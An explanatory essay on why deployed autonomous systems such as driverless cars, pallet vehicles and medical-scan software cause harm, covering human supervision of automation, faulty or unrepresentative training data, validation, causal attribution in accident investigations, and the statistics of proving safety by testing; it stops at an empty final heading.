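# Harm from deployed autonomous systems: failures of shared control, faulty data and inadequate validation

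## What shared control, training data and validation mean

Machines and computer programs now drive cars, fly aircraft, read medical scans and settle insurance claims, usually with a person nearby to step in when something goes wrong. Some of these systems have hurt people. Investigators and researchers usually give one or more of three explanations: the person could not catch the machine's error in time, the machine relied on data that was wrong or did not fit the job, or nobody had tested the machine in the conditions where people later used it.

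An invented example involves shared control, training data and validation. A warehouse buys a vehicle that moves pallets by itself. The manufacturer trained the vehicle's camera software on daylight photographs and tested the finished vehicle over two weeks of day shifts. The warehouse runs it at night with half the lights off, while one supervisor watches it on a screen and can press a stop button. After four months without an incident, the supervisor is bored. Then a worker in a dark jacket kneels in an aisle to pick something up. The software does not detect a person, the vehicle does not slow down, and the supervisor presses the button about two seconds too late. The worker goes to hospital with a broken leg.

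### Control, and who has it

*Automation* is a machine or program doing a task that a person did or could do. An *autonomous system*, such as the pallet vehicle, is automation that chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person directing each one. A program that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray and leaves the decision to a doctor has little autonomy, but the two still share a job, and it matters which of them can catch the other's mistakes.

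A *handover* is the passing of control, or of a decision, between a machine and a person, in either direction. Some handovers begin with a request, such as a chime telling a driver to take the wheel. Others begin without one, as in the warehouse, where the software gave no alarm because it had detected nobody, and the supervisor had to notice the danger unaided. *Takeover time* is the time from the request, or from when the hazard becomes visible, until the person is acting on the controls. It tends to be long for people who have only been watching, because they lose awareness and skill (the *out-of-the-loop problem*).

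Road vehicles have the most settled vocabulary for this. It comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Only Levels 2 and 4 matter much for what follows. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes both in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes to the agency. At Level 2, or *partial automation*, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged in driving. At Level 4, the system does all the driving in certain circumstances, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 4 vehicle with nobody on board responsible for it is a *driverless system*. At Level 3, between these two, the system drives but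 a person must be ready to take over on request.

SAE assigns these roles according to the system's design, not the driver's behaviour. It explains that a driver who stops looking at the road while the cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The label "Level 2" therefore describes what the designers expected of the driver, not whether ordinary people can do it. The levels also apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. This can lead to a *mode error*, in which someone takes an action that would suit one state of the machine while it is in another.

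Every such feature has *operating conditions*, which engineers call its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes them as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. They cover roads, speeds and weather for a car, and a range of patients and scanners for a program that reads scans. If the pallet vehicle's manual gave its operating conditions as "indoor aisles" and left out lighting, the declared conditions included the night shift, although the manufacturer had not tested the vehicle in that lighting.

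Problems with operating conditions can lead to problems in how people use a system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse a hypothetical airport where software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In one possible failure, a busy controller takes too long to understand a recommendation. After a few of these, the controller may stop reading the recommendations (disuse) or accept them without understanding them (misuse). Tracing this failure back leads to input data at the edge of the operating conditions and a program whose output changes a lot when its input changes a little. An investigator who looked only at the controller would see human error. Their method lists possible failures while a system is still on paper, but does not estimate how often they happen.

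### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that a product matches its specification. *Validation* is evidence that the product does what its users need under real conditions. Suppose the specification for the pallet vehicle required it to stop a metre short of a standing adult in a lit aisle in 999 trials out of 1,000. The engineers run the trials properly and the vehicle passes, which completes verification. But the specification did not include kneeling workers or half-lit aisles, so verification would not show whether the vehicle stops safely in those cases.

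The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses "validation" in nearly this sense. Its regulation, quoted by the clinical research company WCG, calls for objective evidence that requirements "for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". AI developers often use the word differently. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FDA acknowledged in draft guidance of January 2025 that the AI community applies "validation" to curating data and tuning a model, work that can be part of training.

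The two meanings of "validation" are easy to confuse. A developer who describes a model as "validated on 10,000 images" may mean that the team used those images to choose between versions of it. The images then helped to build the model, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on patients in another hospital. *External validation* is stricter and means testing the finished model on people or places whose data was not used to build it. Even a separate test set can mislead if there is *data leakage*, meaning that the training or test data contains information that would not be available when the model is used, such as a mark a doctor made on a scan after reaching a diagnosis.

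Validation also goes out of date. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. It can be present from the first day or develop later. According to DLA Piper, the FDA is concerned that a device may be sensitive to differences between development data and real data, and that the data may drift further over the device's life. If the warehouse had tested at night in March and changed the staff uniform in June, the March tests would have been sound when they were run but would not have covered the new uniform.

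Larwood and colleagues suggest a safety margin around the expected operating conditions, or a warning when the system nears their edge. They add that the edge may be hard to detect and that how to validate such conditions is still an open research question. Extensive testing also has statistical limits, because a system may have to run for a very long time before a rare failure appears.

### Three kinds of data fault

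"Bad data" covers at least three different faults, and the check that finds one will often miss the others.

Records can be wrong. Someone labelling photographs for the pallet vehicle might mark a crouching worker as a sack, or a faulty sensor might record the wrong distance. Developers can find these errors by comparing a sample of records with the things they describe.

Records can also be accurate but unrepresentative. Every photograph in the manufacturer's collection may be correctly labelled, yet all of them may show daylight. Checking each record against reality would not reveal this problem, and collecting more daylight photographs would not fix it. An auditor has to compare the make-up of the collection with the people and conditions the system will encounter, which requires someone to know what those will be.

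The hardest fault to detect is an accurate record of the wrong quantity. Suppose the manufacturer wants the vehicle to slow down in dangerous aisles and trains it on the warehouse's accident log. The log is accurate and covers every aisle on every shift, but it includes only reported accidents. If night staff report fewer of their accidents, the software will treat night work as safe. A quantity recorded in place of the one that matters is called a *proxy label*. Another example is medical cost used in place of illness. A proxy label can pass the checks for accuracy and coverage, and software trained on it can score very well in testing because the developers usually test against the proxy as well.

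Published lists of AI failures do not always make these distinctions. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) sorts causes into 28 factors, 11 of which concern the system's inputs. The list includes defective sensors, obsolete training data, missing scenarios and too few records of some groups, but none of the 28 factors is clearly a proxy label. Chanda and Banerjee consider a processing fault only after ruling out an input fault, and an output fault only after ruling out both. They accept that one failure can have several causes and that their categories are not airtight. But a count made this way would put a failure with faults at two stages under the earlier stage only, which would make causes look more separate than they are.

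Data faults and poor validation are hard to separate because they often have the same origin. A team that has only daylight photographs will train on some and test on the rest. The test score will be high because the test includes no night scenes, which are where the lack of training data makes the vehicle dangerous.

### Assigning a harm to a cause

Lawyers and accident investigators mostly begin with the *but-for test*. They consider whether the harm would still have happened without the suspected cause if everything else had stayed the same. If it would not have happened, the suspected cause was a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that lawyers use this test to settle "cause in fact", and then decide whether the link is close enough to make somebody liable, which they call "proximate cause".

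In the warehouse case, all three suspected causes pass the test. The software would probably have detected the worker if its training data had included night photographs. An alert supervisor would have pressed the button in time. A trial on the night shift would probably have exposed the problem, but only by prompting somebody to add the photographs or keep the vehicle off nights, so the lack of a trial worked partly through the faulty data. Each cause was necessary and none was enough alone. Investigators regard that as normal, and *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes accidents in the same way. So even if human error causes 60 per cent of accidents, those same accidents can have other causes too, and the percentages for all causes can add up to far more than 100.

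The but-for test includes too many factors. Investigators at the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, give the example of a train driver who arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves late and collides with a bus on a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but studying the lateness would not make the railway safer. The bureau therefore counts only factors that increase risk and have a meaningful relation to the accident.

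The but-for test also misses some causes. In the standard example, two huntsmen fire at the same moment and each shot alone would have killed the victim, so under the test neither man caused the death. Safety systems with back-ups can produce the same problem. If the supervisor was asleep and the stop button was broken, fixing only one of these would not have prevented the harm, so neither counts as a cause. The ATSB describes one remedy, which is to count anything that was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. Under this version, the sleeping supervisor and the broken button both count as causes. The bureau notes that this version is more complex, leaves some problems unsolved and has not been widely used.

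Agencies state causes differently in their official reports. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identifies one or more *probable causes* and any contributing factors, according to its *Aviation Investigation Classification*. The board's five members vote on the wording, according to NTSB guidance (2024). International aviation rules, quoted in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) by the pilots' federation IFALPA, define causes as whatever "led to" the accident. A *contributing factor* has to meet a looser standard than but-for causation, namely that its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

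The pilots want the word "cause" removed. They argue that journalists often read only the paragraph under that heading, and that hindsight then leads people to treat a hurried decision as the cause and blame the person who made it. Some governments that ICAO consulted before its 2008 meeting disagreed. They argued that naming a cause guides prevention, and that other parties would supply their own if there were no official one.

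The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses the term "contributing factor" instead of "cause". ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines this as something without which the accident, its severity or *another contributing factor* would probably not have occurred, where "probably" means a likelihood of 66 per cent or more. The last part of the definition can change which factors are included. Suppose an investigator believes that a tight budget led to a missing night trial, which led to missing photographs, which led to the injury, and is 70 per cent sure of each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. An investigator who judged the budget directly against the injury would therefore leave it out. The bureau would include it because it judges each link separately. It justifies this approach in *Analysis,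 Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* by its focus on future safety.

Australia's aviation regulator thought 66 per cent too low, and a Queensland coroner doubted in 2007 that anyone could measure such judgements so precisely. But the ATSB's predecessor had for years used a stricter rule, listing only factors with a certain or nearly certain link to the accident. The ATSB recalls that those lists were mostly technical problems and pilots' actions, and rarely included organisations. Something similar probably happens with autonomous systems. The supervisor's late press of the button is easier to link to the injury, because it was filmed seconds before, than the choice of training photographs, which were chosen years earlier in another company's office. A stricter standard of proof will therefore more often leave the supervisor's action as the only factor listed.

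Besides contributing factors, the ATSB has a second category, "other factor that increased risk". It cautions that a factor often ends up there because there was too little evidence to decide whether it contributed. A factor's absence from the official list of contributing factors is therefore only weak evidence that it did not contribute.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

Theory explains why a failure is likely and what would make it worse, but gives no rates. Experiments vary one thing at a time and come closest to isolating a cause, though usually in a simplified task. Observation of everyday use shows what people do once a system is familiar, but is weaker evidence of why they do it. Accident investigations can reconstruct how several causes combined in a single event, but because they start from harm, they miss cases where the same combination did none. Data audits find wrong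 or skewed records, and hospital retests measure how a finished model performs on patients whose data was not used to build it, but neither shows by itself that anyone was harmed. Collections of incident reports help identify recurring patterns but are a poor basis for comparing risk. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that its counts are not adjusted for miles driven, and that a manufacturer may report more crashes simply because its cars transmit crash data automatically.

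## The theory of why supervising automation is hard

The warehouse supervisor's only task was to watch a screen and press a button if a vehicle failed to stop. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that when people fail at such work, much of the fault lies in the task itself, though it looks easy and failure is often blamed on carelessness. The paper mainly concerns industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from flight decks, and much of the later theory about supervising machines builds on it.

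### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to automate as much of their work as possible. But a designer can automate only what someone knows how to specify in advance, which tends to be the routine part. The operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

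Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. After years of watching a machine do this work, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. The resulting swings also make faults harder to diagnose, because a strange reading could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's last adjustment. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than the routine work did.

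Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching cannot replace this experience. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants, and she worried that their successors would never acquire the same skills.

Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a machine within seconds has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

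Operators also have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that it is "impossible" for even highly motivated people to keep up effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That is probably too strong, since people in vigilance experiments usually still detect some signals, though fewer as time passes. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators log readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

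Part of the argument applies even to a person who is alert and skilled. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the person has no sound basis for overruling it.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a pump slowly loses pressure and the controller opens a valve to compensate. The pressure reading stays normal until the valve is fully open, and the operator then takes over a process that is already out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

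The remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should stop itself. If a failure leaves several minutes, an operator may be able to work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Operators could keep their skills by controlling the process by hand briefly each shift or by practising on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The systems that fail least often may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over.

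After retiring from the NTSB, Barry Strauch wrote in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that the problems remained despite decades of research and many accident investigations. His view fits Bainbridge's argument, but accident investigators mostly see cases where supervision failed.

### What rare failures do to practice

If a system fails once in 10,000 hours, someone who uses it for 500 hours a year will meet a failure once in 20 years on average. Assuming failures come at random and at a constant rate, about 5 per cent of users will meet one in any given year, and about 61 per cent will meet none in ten years. Most users will have had no practice at handling a failure when their first one comes.

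The company that sells the system, however, has to consider failures across all its users. Suppose 100,000 users run the system for 50 million hours a year, and it fails 5,000 times. If they miss 20 per cent of these failures, 1,000 go uncaught. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, so it fails 500 times a year. But users now have less practice and less reason to watch. If they miss 80 per cent of the failures, the number uncaught falls from 1,000 to 400.

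In this example the improved machine is safer overall, even though its supervisors have become much worse, so Bainbridge's argument does not show that automation makes a system more dangerous. It shows that it is a mistake to assume people will keep catching the same share of failures. A company that assumed this would expect 100 uncaught failures a year, when the true number is 400.

The constant rate is a simplification, because real failures often cluster in particular conditions, like the half-lit aisles in the warehouse. A driver whose commute includes a junction the car handles badly may meet the same failure every morning and learn to expect it. The argument from lost practice is strongest for failures without such a pattern.

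### Failures of supervision that look alike

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted the problems by what people do with a machine. *Misuse* is relying on it too much. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who will work with the result, so that the operator's role is a by-product of the automation. They thought abuse could promote both misuse and disuse. Other researchers use narrower terms, and it can be hard to tell which one fits a particular case.

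The *out-of-the-loop problem* can affect someone who is paying full attention. Suppose the warehouse supervisor is watching the screen when the control software freezes with six vehicles moving. The supervisor sees the failure at once but needs several seconds to work out which vehicle is heading for a person, because the software had been planning the routes. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task. When the program helping people failed, low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had moved from active to passive processing of information.

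A *mode error* can happen to someone who is actively in control. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. In a 2000 presentation, Endsley listed the possibility that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation correctly carried out an instruction that the crew did not know they had given.

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods explained why mode errors change as automation grows. A simple machine changes mode only when somebody switches it. A modern flight system can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode without having touched anything. This is close to the out-of-the-loop problem, but the remedies differ. A prominent label showing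 the current mode might prevent the mode error, but it would not show the warehouse supervisor where six vehicles are going.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice, or missing a problem it fails to flag, despite having evidence that the machine is wrong. This definition covers some reasonable decisions. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether a scan shows a tumour. The doctor is right on 90 per cent of scans and the program on 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14 scans in 100, of which the program is right on 9.5 and the doctor on 4.5. A doctor who always defers to the program will be wrong in about a third of the disagreements, and in each of those cases an investigator will find evidence that the doctor set aside. Yet the doctor will make fewer errors by always deferring than by never deferring. To show that people reason badly about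 a machine's advice, researchers have to compare people's choices over many cases with what those people could have achieved by using both sources well.

*Overreliance* is depending on a machine beyond what it can do, and it includes never looking for contrary evidence. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Overreliance may not fully explain the accident, because the crew also misunderstood which mode the satellite receiver was in. The receiver had lost its signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. Either better monitoring or a clearer display might have prevented the grounding.

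Disuse often follows false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of these to designers who ignored how rare the hazard was. Suppose an alarm makes a million checks, and one check in 10,000 involves a real hazard. If the alarm detects 99 per cent of hazards and sounds wrongly on 1 per cent of safe checks, it will catch 99 of the 100 hazards and give 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 will be real. Making the alarm less sensitive might cut false alarms to 1,000 but also cut the hazards caught to 80. About one alarm in 13 would then be real, but 20 hazards would pass without a warning.

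An operator who ignores the more sensitive alarm will be right 99 times in 100, so it is hard to call the operator careless even when the alarm is real. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) calls this the cry-wolf effect and cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

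People also reject automation for other reasons. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. A manager would call that disuse, but it also gave the operators practice they would need in an emergency.

### Four stages of automation

These problems do not arise equally with every kind of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. An insurance claim shows the difference:

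- **Gathering information:** a program collects the customer's policy, medical records and past claims.
- **Analysing it:** the program estimates how likely it is that the policy covers the treatment.
- **Deciding:** the program recommends rejecting the claim.
- **Acting:** the program sends the rejection letter.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the deciding stage, the model has a ten-level scale, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels for cars.

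Wickens and colleagues later predicted from this work that automation that covers more stages, or covers them more fully, would help more while it works and leave people coping worse when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect. Slides published by NASA compare automation to a tree: "the higher it stands, the harder it falls." For example, an insurance clerk whose program only collects records still has to read them and form a view, but if the program also decides claims and sends the letters, the clerk may know nothing about a claim until the customer complains.

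More automation could also have the opposite effect, because it frees people to think ahead. Bainbridge cited a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. So the prediction describes only a tendency, and later experiments have tested its strength.

Even if the prediction is right, it does not follow that designers should automate less. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any hour, *g* the gain from extra automation in a normal hour, and *l* the extra loss when a failure occurs. The extra automation is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × *l*. With one failure in 10,000 hours, the extra loss per failure would have to be 9,999 times the hourly gain to cancel out the benefit. The loss will rarely be that large for an office program that saves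 a few minutes an hour, but it could be for an aircraft system that saves the same amount of time, because one badly handled failure can kill everyone on board.

### What counts as an automation failure

The prediction concerns what happens when automation fails, but critics argue that researchers have not agreed on what counts as failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) object to two definitions. A narrow one counts only breakdowns, such as the automation stopping or giving wrong output. A very broad one counts anything the automation does that people did not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that both limit how much a theory of human performance can explain, and they describe three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition.

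Automation can fail even when every part of it works as its designers intended. Skraaning (2024) lists some of these "systemic" failures in a presentation: automation may keep working toward its set target while the plant around it is failing, it may mask the fault from the operators, or two automatic systems may work against each other. A controller that opens a valve to make up for a weak pump is one example. An experimenter who simply switches the automation off will learn little about such failures, because people can see at once that it has stopped.

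The definition of automation failure also affects whether any result could count against the theory. In an earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned why design guidance relied on a model of "questionable predictive value". They had tested experienced crews in a nuclear plant simulator and not found the predicted harm. Some defenders of the prediction replied that a valve had failed in that test, not the automation. If researchers can decide after seeing the results whether a fault was an automation failure, they can explain away any result they dislike. Other defenders accepted the valve fault as a fair test but objected that eight crews were too few to detect a difference.

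Defenders also point out, reasonably, that the prediction is about probability, so a few contrary studies cannot refute it. But unless defenders can say how much more likely poor performance becomes, and in which tasks, the prediction is of little use to designers.

Widening the definition of automation failure also creates problems. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to study failures within a system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept as the system's boundaries expand. Almost any bad outcome is a failure of the system if the system includes the training, manuals and staffing. But when only the software is included, a fault elsewhere can easily look like the operator's mistake.

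### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Elish compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In Elish's account, the operators received much of the blame even though they had limited control over what the machines did.

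Together with Bainbridge's argument, this suggests how a bad design can stay in use. A designer gives the operator a task that people do badly, the operator fails at it, and the company records a human error. If the company then only retrains or dismisses the operator, the next operator gets the same task.

The nearest person is sometimes at fault, as when a driver watches a film in a car that requires a driver's attention. The threat of blame may also keep some people alert, and manufacturers do sometimes pay damages or recall their products. None of this contradicts Elish's argument, which is about blame out of proportion to control. A stronger objection is that a few well-chosen histories can show how blame shifts to the operator, but not how often. Investigators who list only near-certain causes, as the ATSB's predecessor did, may also produce the same pattern without protecting anyone.

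### What would refute each theory

Each of these theories describes what is more likely to happen, so no single accident could refute it. To test it, researchers would have to compare groups of people or cases. Mode error and automation bias certainly occur, so only the claims about their causes could be refuted.

| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Skill fades without practice | People who have only watched a machine for years take over as smoothly as people who ran the process by hand last week. |
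| Attention fades on a quiet watch | People without alarms detect rare faults as often in the third hour as in the first ten minutes. |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | After a failure, people who were only watching decide as quickly and as well as people who were in control. |
| Mode error | People make the same wrong entries just as often on a machine that has only one mode. |
| Automation bias | People who receive wrong advice make no more errors than people who see the same evidence without advice. |
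| Overreliance | People check a machine as often after a year without faults as they do the day after a fault. |
| Disuse after false alarms | People respond to an alarm equally fast whether 1 in 100 or 90 in 100 of its warnings are real. |
| More automation helps in routine work and hurts in failure | Across many tasks, with failures defined in advance, people whose machines decide and act cope with failures as well as people whose machines only gather information. |
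| The nearest person absorbs the blame | Where the operator had no realistic chance to prevent the harm, courts and investigators blame the designers at least as often as the operator. |

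## The statistics of testing and the limits of training data

Supervision would matter less if the machine almost never failed, and a company may hope to show this by testing. Showing that serious failures are rare takes far more testing than most people expect. Software trained on data adds another difficulty because it can pass a test for reasons that no longer hold in use.

### What a clean test record shows

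Suppose the pallet vehicle from the warehouse runs *n* trials without a failure. Let *p* be its true chance of failing in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, meaning that a machine with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time.

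The vehicle's specification allowed one failure in 1,000 trials. A thousand trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. A vehicle that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. The engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the vehicle meets the specification.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

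Demonstrating safety takes the fewest miles if the vehicles have no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed if failures do occur, and did the same for injuries and crashes. The column headings show human drivers' rates per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
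| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the second row is so high because the precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of deaths observed, not the number of miles driven. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths.

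Fleets have grown since 2016, when Google was testing 55 cars. Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, recently recalled thousands of vehicles, as Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. At Kalra and Paddock's assumed pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months but would still need about 17 years to cover 11 billion.

Developers can measure injuries and crashes much sooner. But to infer a death rate from this data, they have to assume that the system's crashes are as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. A system that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving fast would violate that assumption.

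The human fatality rate is also hard to establish. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. In a 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, wrote that companies have an incentive to choose flattering comparisons, such as comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving. The same problem affects the crash rates of today's driverless fleets.

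Another assumption of the test is that every mile is an independent trial. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and related posts that all the cars in a fleet share the same software defects, and that unusual events, such as a blizzard or Halloween, often reach many cars at once. A fleet could drive 275 million clean miles between January and September and then meet thousands of pedestrians in costume in one evening.

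The other assumption is that the test measures the machine alone. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, developers almost always tested with a trained operator ready to take over, so a clean record reflected both the car and the operator. To assess the car alone, analysts have to reconstruct, for each intervention, what it would have done if the operator had not stepped in. If they judge too many of those moments harmless, the company may remove the operator based on a record the operator helped produce.

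### When the software changes

Software repaired after a fault is found in testing is, strictly speaking, a different product. Koopman and colleagues point out that a repair can introduce a new fault. A developer who relies on road testing alone would therefore have to restart the count of miles after every fix. In his 2025 post, Koopman wrote that each software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience.

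The fleet of 3,000 cars would cover about 12.6 million miles a week. By the 3/*n* rule, a week without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 24 per 100 million miles, or about 22 times the rate for human drivers.

Discarding all the miles driven before a software update is usually too strict. If an update changes only the passenger's map display, the braking record still counts. This is harder to argue when engineers fix a fault by retraining the software on new data, because they cannot point to the few lines they changed and show that the rest is the same. They could give the old miles partial credit, but how much is a matter of judgement.

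Some developers make the opposite mistake and stop counting any failure they believe they have fixed. By that reasoning, no number of test failures could count against a system. Koopman and colleagues argue that the developer would have to show that each diagnosis was correct and that few other faults remain.

The second condition is hard to meet if a system has very many rare faults. Suppose 10,000 different situations would each cause a fatal crash, and each arises once in a trillion miles. Together they cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the human death rate. In a billion miles of testing, the team would encounter about ten of them. Fixing all ten would leave 9,990 and reduce the crash rate by only 0.1 per cent.

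### Simulation and records of human driving

In a simulator, developers can stage a known danger thousands of times, such as a child running out from behind a van in heavy rain, without waiting for it to happen or putting anyone at risk. They can also test new software on the old scenes overnight, which makes up for some of the evidence lost with each update.

Simulated tests are only as reliable as the simulator. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and choosing a valid place to grip, and tested the arm both in simulation and on a physical rig. Some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. A proposal put to the UN's vehicle standards forum in June 2026 would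 make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Even with a perfect simulator, developers would still have to decide which scenes to include. If nobody thinks of a kneeling worker, a simulated warehouse will not contain one. Rerunning the same scenes and fixing the software until it passes removes only the faults that those scenes can reveal.

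Test designers also tend to choose ordinary examples. *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a test in which a white man of average build, in neutral summer clothing, crosses the street. Stopping for this pedestrian demonstrates a minimum ability, but it does not show that the car would stop for people of other sizes or in other clothes.

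Developers therefore need records from real roads to find out what else happens there. Cars with human drivers can collect many of these records, but Koopman and colleagues explain that the drivers' caution keeps some situations out of them. Suppose an automatic emergency brake works badly when there is an obstacle in a tight curve. People usually slow down before tight curves, so the brake rarely has to act in one, and years of records reveal no problem. A driverless car that takes the curve faster will depend on the brake in the situation that the records omit.

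Crash records are also incomplete, because they list situations in which people fail. A machine may handle all of those well and still fail at something that people do safely every day. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Stillman. Training data probably has a similar gap. Recordings of careful drivers show few cars drifting towards a kerb, so software trained on them has few examples of how to recover.

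### Rare hazards and false alarms

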